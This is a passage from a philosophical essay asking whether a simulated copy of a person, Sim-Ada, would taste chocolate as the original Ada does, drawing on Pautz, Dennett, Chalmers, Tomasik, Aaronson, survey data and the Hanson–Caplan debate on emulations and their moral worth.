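He then imagines two creatures from different species, Yuck and Yum. Both eat a food whose chemical C acts on their taste systems. The food is poisonous to Yuck and nourishing to Yum, so their species have evolved different neural responses to C. Yuck recoils from the food, while Yum wants more. Pautz adds that the harm and the nourishment come from a second chemical that has no effect on taste, so externalists can't say that one creature tracks poison and the other tracks nourishment. Both track only C, so the tracking view implies that C tastes the same to both. Pautz finds that unbelievable, as will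 most people.

However, Yuck and Yum taste the same chemical but differ inside, whereas Ada and Sim-Ada match inside but taste different things. The Yuck and Yum example shows that the inner process makes a difference, but not that it is the only thing that does. Pautz says in that paper that his argument is compatible with a mixed view, on which inner processes, the properties tracked and behaviour jointly determine experience. On such a view, digital chocolate might still taste different from cocoa. The Brains Blog's *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* makes a related complaint, that Pautz's 2006 argument works only against theories based solely on the input.

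Naive realists are harder to persuade with this evidence. They think that in ordinary perception the character of an experience comes from the properties of the thing perceived, which the brain merely reveals. On their view, Sim-Ada could not have the experience Ada has, because there is no cocoa in front of her. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that scientific findings count against naive realism only when combined with philosophical premises that naive realists already reject.

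Still, the evidence removes much of the reason to expect a difference. The mixed view requires some aspect of taste that only the outside world can explain, but the resemblances between tastes, which seemed the obvious candidate, match resemblances in nerve activity. Pautz thinks the science favours the simpler view, internalism, on which the character of an experience depends entirely on what happens inside the subject.

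If internalism is true, the digital chocolate can't be the reason Sim-Ada tastes nothing, but she might still taste nothing because of what is inside the computer. Tononi and Koch, whom Pautz counts among the internalists, hold that view.

Internalism also has difficulty explaining how experiences represent shapes. Pautz imagines a brain that forms by chance in an empty universe and enters the same state as the brain of someone looking at a tomato. Internalists have to say that it has an experience of something round, although it has never interacted with a round object. Pautz concludes that internalists can't use causes or functions to explain how experiences represent shapes, and should accept the relation as basic. Ada feels the corners of a square piece of chocolate on her tongue. If Sim-Ada feels corners too, internalists have to explain this without appealing to anything square, and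 nothing in the computer's memory need be square.

### When the basic reality is a computation

Schwitzgebel suggests that space might be like sweetness. On one plausible view, ice cream is sweet because of the experiences it tends to produce in us. Milk tastes sweet to some people and not to others, and aliens who found different things sweet wouldn't be mistaken. Kant held that space, too, belongs to things only as they appear to us. Schwitzgebel claims only that this could be true, and he uses simulated people to show how.

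No direction in Sim-Ada's simulated city leads to the computer that runs her. The computer need not even be in space. Schwitzgebel describes an immaterial soul called Angel, who remembers a musical note for each whole number and changes the notes one at a time according to fixed rules. With a perfect memory, Angel could carry out any computation that a laptop can. If computation is enough for a mind, as Schwitzgebel assumes for the sake of argument, Angel could run Sim-Ada and her chocolate. The chocolate would be square and sweet to her, and no experiment she did could reveal the notes.

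Ada can't rule out that her own world is like this. If it is, her cocoa is as digital as Sim-Ada's, and she has enjoyed it all her life without suspecting that it was. This weakens the intuition that chocolate must be solid stuff, rather than data, to have a taste. The tracking argument survives, though, because it requires only that different properties cause the two tastes, and both properties could be digital.

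Schwitzgebel warns against taking too much comfort in the idea that life in a simulation would be mostly as it seems, since a simulation might contain only one room and last only two hours. If the engineers run Sim-Ada for a single ten-second bite, she is wrong about her childhood and will never eat a second piece. She also hasn't had time to learn a word from digital chocolate or to live in conditions that are normal for her. Whatever her taste represents must therefore depend on Ada's past or on how the engineers built her.

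### Which versions of the case does this affect?

The original story, in which a computer copies Ada and simulates her eating one piece of chocolate, is one of these short-lived cases. The table shows where a tracking theorist who goes by normal causes, as Tye once did, would expect the taste to differ from Ada's. The table assumes that a computer can have tastes and that a recent copy inherits Ada's normal conditions.

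| Who is tasting | What normally causes the taste | Different from Ada's? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, with her nerves stimulated and no food | Cocoa | No |
| A recent copy, eating simulated chocolate | Cocoa, through Ada's past | No |
| The same copy after many years | Digital chocolate | Yes |
| A lifelong Sim-Ada, eating simulated chocolate | Digital chocolate | Yes |
| A lifelong Sim-Ada, with sensors on real chocolate | Cocoa | No |
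| A living person whom a computer has fed with signals since birth | Computer signals | Yes |

An internalist would answer "no" in every row, as long as the inner processes match. Someone who thinks only living brains have experiences would reject the four rows about simulated people, since on that view simulated people taste nothing, but would still have to decide about the living person in the last row.

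## If no one could tell the difference, is there one, and does it matter?

All the tasters in that table would say their chocolate tastes like chocolate. Anyone who thinks some of them taste something else, or nothing, has to explain why they would all say this.

### Why does Ada say it?

Suppose a neuroscientist knew everything about Ada's brain. He could trace her remark "it tastes of chocolate" back from the muscles of her throat, through the areas that choose words and retrieve memories, to the nerves from her mouth and nose. His explanation would mention only cells and chemicals and have no gaps. An engineer could trace Sim-Ada's remark through the matching steps in the computer. This is a problem for anyone who believes that Sim-Ada tastes nothing.

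1. Processes in the computer fully explain why Sim-Ada says that she tastes chocolate.
2. She has no taste, so a taste plays no part in the explanation.
3. Processes in Ada's brain explain her words in the same way, step for step.
4. So Ada's taste seems to play no part in explaining her words either.
5. If so, Ada would say and believe that she tastes chocolate even if she tasted nothing.

Chalmers calls this puzzle the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Ada is surer of the taste in her mouth than of almost anything else, yet the taste seems to play no part in making her sure. Shanahan's Twin Tononi raises the same problem.

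The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the puzzle to argue against Chalmers, in a passage that Brian Tomasik quotes on his website Reducing Suffering. Yudkowsky's example is the redness of red, but the argument applies equally to bitterness. Chalmers has to posit a bitterness that is not physical and also an entirely separate physical reason why people talk about bitterness. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would posit something and then say that it does nothing.

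The economist Robin Hanson thinks the trouble comes from assuming that nothing can be both a feeling and a cause. In *Beware Concept Intuitions* he argues that we know facts that could have been otherwise, even facts about ourselves, only through causes. If he is right, and Ada knows that she is tasting chocolate, the taste must have helped cause her belief.

Someone could accept this and still deny that Sim-Ada tastes anything. If a vending machine checks coins only by size and weight, a real coin makes it release a bar of chocolate, but a matching metal disc would too. Similarly, a taste may cause Ada's words while something else causes Sim-Ada's. However, it makes no difference to the machine that the coin is genuine money. Likewise, if a process in Ada's brain counts as a taste only because neurons carry it out, the process causes her words, but the fact that it is a taste makes no difference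 to them, and the puzzle returns.

Functionalists avoid this problem because they think a process is a taste if it does what a taste does. Ada's taste therefore explains her words, and Sim-Ada's explains hers. This is one of the better reasons to be a functionalist, although a reader who agrees with Nagel that causal roles leave out the feeling will think functionalists have explained the words without explaining the taste. Chalmers has a partial answer. His law of nature gives Sim-Ada a taste as well, so neither woman is mistaken. But he still has to explain how Ada knows about her taste if it doesn't cause her to believe in it. According to Hanson, people who share Chalmers's view conclude that we have a way of knowing that doesn't depend on causes.

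### Waffles and wine

Ada may reply that she really tastes the chocolate, whereas Sim-Ada only says so. Aaronson considers the same objection in *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk. A robot might say that it enjoys waffles exactly as he would say it, but when he tastes the waffle, he *really* tastes it. He calls this appeal "a complete nonstarter", because nobody else has a reason to take it seriously and he can't know that the robot doesn't really taste the waffle too.

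He adds that it is easy to bias the answer by imagining a robot that acts like a robot. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, describes a machine that might replace the tasters at a wine company. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, and the machine types out "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". Most people feel sure it enjoys nothing. But Sim-Ada has much more going on inside her than this machine. She remembers birthdays with chocolate cake, she gets hungry, and she can change the subject.

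Aaronson thinks something about consciousness is mysterious, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a brain differs from a computer that behaves just like it. They have to say which physical property makes the difference. He thinks Searle's appeal to the brain's causal powers explains no more than saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "sedative virtue".

Aaronson proposes a difference that people could check. Engineers can copy Sim-Ada, rewind her and give her the same bite a hundred times, but nobody knows how to do this with Ada. If a good enough copy of Ada required the exact quantum state of her brain, the laws of physics would make it impossible to create the copy and keep the original. Aaronson speculates that consciousness might need something that can't be copied in this way. If he were right, a Sim-Ada who matched Ada closely enough to have her consciousness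 could not exist alongside her, so the puzzle about their matching words would not arise.

### Two coffee tasters

Dennett's main example concerns Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, who work for the coffee company Maxwell House. They taste the coffee with half a dozen colleagues to make sure its flavour stays the same from year to year. After six years, Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the job. He used to think Maxwell House was the best coffee in the world. He says the coffee tastes just as it did when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated coffee drinker and doesn't like that taste any more.

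Sanborn says something similar has happened to him. He once loved the coffee and no longer likes it. But he still thinks the old taste is the best a coffee can have, and he would love the coffee if it still tasted that way to him. The other tasters agree that the flavour is the same, so he concludes that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or a later stage of his perception.

Chase says his liking for the coffee has changed, while Sanborn says the taste has. Either man could be wrong. Chase's standards might have stayed the same while the taste changed too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn's standards might have risen without his realising it, so that he misremembers how good the coffee used to be, just as people who go back to their old classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or both taste and standards might have changed for each man, in some proportion.

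Dennett allows that tests could help. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, no one should trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If physiologists found a fault in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, it would support his story. But anything the men say or do about the coffee depends on their judgment of it, and that judgment depends both on how the coffee tastes to them and on how they react to the taste. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each man's rating has fallen by 6 points. Then

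fall due to changed taste + fall due to changed standards = 6.

In Dennett's "Quining Qualia", Chase and Sanborn are coffee tasters who no longer like a coffee they once enjoyed. Chase claims that it tastes the same to him and only his standards have changed, while Sanborn claims that only the taste has changed. Good experiments might show that one man is nearer to the truth than the other, but Dennett doubts that they could distinguish a change entirely in standards from one that is mostly in standards and slightly in taste.

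He then argues that even complete knowledge of the brain would leave the question open. Suppose surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time Chase adapts. He calls sugar sweet again, no longer wants gravy on his ice cream, and passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists discover that his brain has adjusted the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones.

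Two explanations fit this discovery. In one, sugar still tastes wrong to Chase, but his memories of how it used to taste have changed too, so he notices nothing odd. In the other, the comparison with memory happens just before the taste arises, and the adjustment has brought the old taste back. To choose between them, the physiologists would need to know whether the taste occurs before or after the comparison, and they have no way to measure that. Chase can't settle it either, since he would say the same thing in both cases, and they only looked at his brain to check what he said.

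Dennett concludes that Chase's opinion about his own taste is like his opinion about whether he has a fever. Chase knows that he used to like the coffee and now doesn't, but until somebody tests him, his view about what has stayed the same is a guess. Philosophers traditionally describe qualia as private, intrinsic properties that words cannot convey and that their owner knows directly. Dennett argues that if Chase needs a laboratory to find out about his, they are not qualia in that sense, and that we should stop talking about qualia altogether. He accepts that Chase has conscious experiences but denies that they have any property that is special in those ways.

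Suppose engineers scan Ada in mid-bite and start the simulation from that moment. Sim-Ada says the chocolate tastes just as it did a second ago. A functionalist would believe her. Özkural would say the taste has a new texture, which she can't notice. Searle would say there is no taste. Her report is consistent with all three views, just as Chase's was consistent with both stories about his operation.

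Sim-Ada's case is harder to settle than Chase's. Chase's nervous system changed over six years, and a big enough change near his tongue would show up in a test. But Sim-Ada's simulated neurons match Ada's by stipulation, so that kind of test can't find a difference between them. The only difference is in the machinery, which everyone already knew about.

Still, the coffee tasters show less than Dennett wants. People are bad at comparing a present taste with one from years ago, but it doesn't follow that Chase could be wrong about whether he is tasting anything at all. Dennett expects the objection that people at least know how things taste to them right now, and he replies that this knowledge is worth little if it doesn't help settle whether Chase or Sanborn is right. It would matter a great deal to Sim-Ada, because if she knows how her chocolate tastes to her now, she isn't a machine that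 tastes nothing. But she would claim to know this whether or not she tasted anything, so her claim doesn't help anyone else tell which is true.

### Is there anything left to find out?

If nobody can tell the rival accounts of Sim-Ada apart, perhaps they don't describe different situations. Illusionists, notably the philosopher Keith Frankish, hold that experiences only seem to have phenomenal character. Ada's brain detects the chocolate, compares it with earlier chocolate and makes her want more. It also keeps a simplified record of this activity, which leads her to judge that the taste is a simple private quality. Illusionists try to explain that judgment and think nothing else needs explaining. On this view, the paradox goes away, because a quality that doesn't exist can't be missing from the explanation of Ada's words. Sim-Ada has matching processes, so she is under the same illusion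 and tastes chocolate in whatever ordinary sense Ada does.

Dennett explains part of the illusion with the cry of an osprey. A bird book describes it as an annoyed-sounding series of short, sharp whistles, which rules out many bird calls but still leaves a broad range. When Dennett imagines hearing the cry, he thinks "so that's what it sounds like", and feels that a thousand more words could not have told him. Somebody who has read about chocolate and then tries it has the same reaction. We can tell apart more sounds and flavours than we have words for. That is enough to make a taste hard to describe, even if nothing about it is indescribable in principle.

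Critics reply that an illusion is itself an experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if a mouthful seems to taste of chocolate, someone is already tasting something. Illusionists answer that "seems" means only that Ada judges and reacts as though she had the special quality. This answer will not satisfy people who think it leaves out the taste.

Tomasik denies a further fact for a different reason. He thinks we use the word "conscious" to sort minds into groups, much as we use "table" to sort furniture. Suppose people at a beach picnic eat their lunch off a flat rock. Once we know the rock's shape and what people do with it, we have nothing more to discover about whether it is a table, and we only have to decide how to use the word. Similarly, Tomasik says, once engineers have told us everything that happens in a computer running a digital mind, we have to decide whether "tasting"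 covers it. Factual questions remain only after we choose a definition. He compares this to justice, where people first have to say what they mean by a just society and can then investigate how just a particular one is.

Realists reply that something can be true even if no one can check it. The number of cocoa pods in the world at noon on 1 January 1800 was odd or even, but nobody will ever know which. There could likewise be a fact about whether Sim-Ada tastes anything. The comparison is imperfect because someone could have counted the pods, whereas no one can say what observation would have revealed Sim-Ada's taste. But a realist can say that Ada understands the question from her own case, by attending to the taste in her mouth and asking whether Sim-Ada has that kind of experience too.

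Adriano Mannino put a similar point to Tomasik, using pain. Tomasik answered that pointing works for electrons because all electrons are physically identical. Minds differ, so pointing to one state of one mind doesn't settle how similar another state has to be to count as pain. This is a good reply about insects, but it is less convincing about Sim-Ada, who resembles Ada in everything except what she runs on. Still, Ada can't learn by pointing whether being made of neurons is part of what she is pointing at.

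Nobody could check Sim-Ada's taste, but that alone is not a good reason to say there is no truth about it. The paradox of phenomenal judgment is a better reason, because the hidden fact would have to be able to change without changing anyone's beliefs, including the taster's.

### What philosophers think

In 2020 Chalmers and his colleagues asked professional philosophers for their views on 100 questions in the PhilPapers survey, named after an online index of philosophy. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 1,785 respondents. One question was which groups have some conscious members. The answers below come from a blog summary, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021).

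| Group | Philosophers who said some members are conscious |
|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% |
| Cats | 89% |
| Newborn babies | 84% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Plants | 7% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3% |
| Particles | 2% |

The figure for future AI was lower than users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted. Their combined forecast, which Pablo (2019) had invited in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, was about 53 per cent. The other 61 per cent of philosophers don't necessarily think that no machine will ever be conscious, since some may have been undecided. The question also didn't mention simulated people. A philosopher who doubts that a clever program would taste anything might still make an exception for a neuron-level copy of Ada.

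Another question in PhilPeople's *Survey questions* was closer to her case: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the respondents, 54 per cent chose death, 27 per cent chose survival, and 4 per cent said that there was no fact of the matter. But this question is about who the upload is. Someone could believe that Sim-Ada enjoys her chocolate and still answer "death" if they think Ada is gone and the person eating is somebody new. Chalmers has a similar worry. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he says that he would rather replace his neurons gradually, since he might not survive if someone destroyed his brain and made a copy.

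Philosophers also disagree about the theories behind these answers. According to *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 per cent towards non-physicalism. Yet 62 per cent said that there is a hard problem of consciousness, meaning a special difficulty in explaining why brain processes come with experience. Many evidently find experience puzzling but don't think it is non-physical.

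### Duck calls

Hanson has argued about emulated people for years with his fellow economist Bryan Caplan. Their argument began with cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them. Hanson would be content if his neurons lasted well enough for someone to upload him into a computer. Caplan objected that an upload is merely a simulation and would not be Hanson. He asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone blew off his biological head with a shotgun after the upload. Hanson answered, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

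In *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson defends this by claiming that we never feel our parts. The atoms in Ada's brain are constantly being replaced, and she doesn't notice. On his view, she has only ever felt the signals that her cells send one another, so if new parts sent the same signals, she would feel what she feels now. Hanson may be right, but Ada's failure to notice is weak evidence for his view, because people who believe that chips could alter a taste also expect that she wouldn't notice, as in the dancing qualia case.

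In his reply, *A Philosophical Bet*, Caplan says that no physics textbook even tries to connect the firing of neurons with his feeling of pain, and that he is surer of his pain than of any physics. He adds that nobody can see pain through a microscope. He thinks that if brain science teaches anything here, it is that feelings need a biological brain. Hanson had suggested that a better scientific education would change his mind, so Caplan proposed a bet. Hanson would choose some scientific reading, and Caplan would report honestly how it had affected his confidence. If he became less confident, he would pay Hanson for the time spent choosing the reading, and if he became more confident, Hanson would pay him for the time spent reading it. Caplan expected Hanson to refuse, because he thought they disagreed about starting assumptions and not about the science. A reader on Econlib (2009) complained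 that neither man was adding anything new, since we still have no physical explanation of consciousness.

The dispute revived when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work. In a post on Econlib, Caplan argued that words are poor evidence of feelings. A diary describes thoughts and feelings, but nothing written in it could convince us that the diary itself has them. *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than a mouse does, but we attribute feelings to the mouse and not to the book. A monk under a vow of silence is still conscious. Caplan compares the view that a machine is conscious if it acts conscious to the view that anything that quacks like a duck is a duck, which is false because duck calls also quack.

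One commenter answered that none of Caplan's examples fools anybody. To mimic a person closely, a book would have to give varied replies to whatever people said to it. Sim-Ada can do that, and her internal workings also resemble Ada's. Someone who opened a duck call and found a working heart, lungs and duck's brain, all made of plastic, would be less sure what to call it. Caplan's examples give us reason not to trust Sim-Ada's words alone, but we can learn little from them about a system that produces its words the way Ada does.

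Caplan asked Hanson to rate several possible futures from 0 to 10 (Econlib, 2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to a future with ems, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans go extinct a year after the ems arrive. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite number of ems would not make up for it. Hanson called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory", on which only creatures with the right number of protons in their atoms matter. That was unfair, since Caplan's objection is that the ems may feel nothing. If they do feel nothing, the future Hanson rated 4.9 would have nobody in it to benefit. Hanson also pointed out that a fall from 5 to 4.9 would be an enormous loss if the future is worth enough.

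### What is Sim-Ada's pleasure worth?

Caplan and Hanson were arguing about welfare, for which the pleasantness of Sim-Ada's chocolate may matter more than its flavour. The two could match Ada's to different degrees. It is fairly easy to suppose that the hardware gives Sim-Ada an alien flavour without her noticing, but harder to suppose that she finds the chocolate disgusting and yet savours it, asks for more and is sorry when it runs out. Pleasure seems to be more closely tied to behaviour than flavour is. So someone who thinks Sim-Ada has experiences can be more confident that she enjoys her chocolate than that it tastes to her as Ada's does to Ada.

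Dennett doubts that flavour and liking are so separate. When Chase told his wife that the taste was the same but he had stopped liking it, she said that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might say that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, he would never have gone on drinking it. Dennett also imagines a pill that will make cauliflower, which he loathes, taste exactly the same to him except that he will like it. He suspects this is a contradiction. After taking the pill, he would agree that the taste was in a way the same, since cauliflower hadn't turned into chocolate cake, but he would resist saying that it tasted as it used to. If liking is part of what gives a flavour its character, then a Sim-Ada who enjoys her chocolate as Ada does already shares part of Ada's experience of the taste, though the rest could still differ.

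Whether such a difference matters depends on what makes an experience good. Some utilitarians hold that only pleasure does. On their view, Sim-Ada's bite is as good as Ada's if it is equally pleasant, however strange the flavour.

In the interview, Chalmers says "Without consciousness no value," but he thinks other things matter too. He imagines two people who both want a monogamous partner and believe they have one, though only one of them is right. Their conscious states are the same throughout, but he thinks the deceived person's life goes less well because it isn't the life that person wanted. On this view, a recent copy of Ada may be slightly worse off than Ada. The copy's word "chocolate" still refers to cocoa, so unlike a lifelong Sim-Ada, she doesn't get what she asks for.

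Chalmers also values close relationships and understanding, and he thinks a virtual world can provide both. A simulation that lasts one bite can't provide much of either.

Chalmers thinks consciousness matters most to the moral status of simulated people. If they are conscious like us, they matter as much as we do, and no one should create them and switch them off just for convenience. If Tononi and Koch are right, no simulated person running on a conventional computer is conscious, and giving Sim-Ada burnt chocolate all day would hurt nobody. Chalmers remarks that it might then be smart to build such systems, since they could do useful work without having moral status. He is not certain that they would lack it, because intelligence or planning might carry some moral weight without consciousness. But if he had to kill either an unconscious being or an equivalent conscious one, he would kill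 the unconscious one.

People who deny that there is a further fact can still care about pleasure. Tomasik says that ice cream is only atoms in a certain arrangement, and that knowing this doesn't make it taste any less good. He thinks we have to decide which physical processes to care about. He would not care about a short program just because it stores the word "infinity" in a field called "Pleasure". Sim-Ada differs from such a program because her processes match Ada's neuron for neuron. Someone who values Ada's pleasure for the way it works in her has no reason to value Sim-Ada's less. Someone else might value pleasure only as a process in a living body, and on Tomasik's view we couldn't say that this person has the facts wrong.

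The engineers may have to act before anyone settles these questions. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that Sim-Ada feels pleasure, and they can run a million copies of her eating chocolate. If they weight the pleasure by its probability, it counts as much as the pleasure of a hundred thousand people who certainly enjoy a piece. On Caplan's view it counts for nothing, and giving up any real person's chocolate for it would be a mistake. If the chocolate is burnt, the same calculation makes the risk of disgust count as much as the certain disgust of a hundred thousand people.

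Even if the engineers were certain that Sim-Ada feels pleasure, they would have to decide how to count it. Aaronson asks about a computer that runs the same program three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors. He doesn't know whether it would produce three consciousnesses or one. If it would produce three, the engineers could triple the pleasure from a simulated piece of chocolate by adding two spare processors, without changing anything Sim-Ada says.
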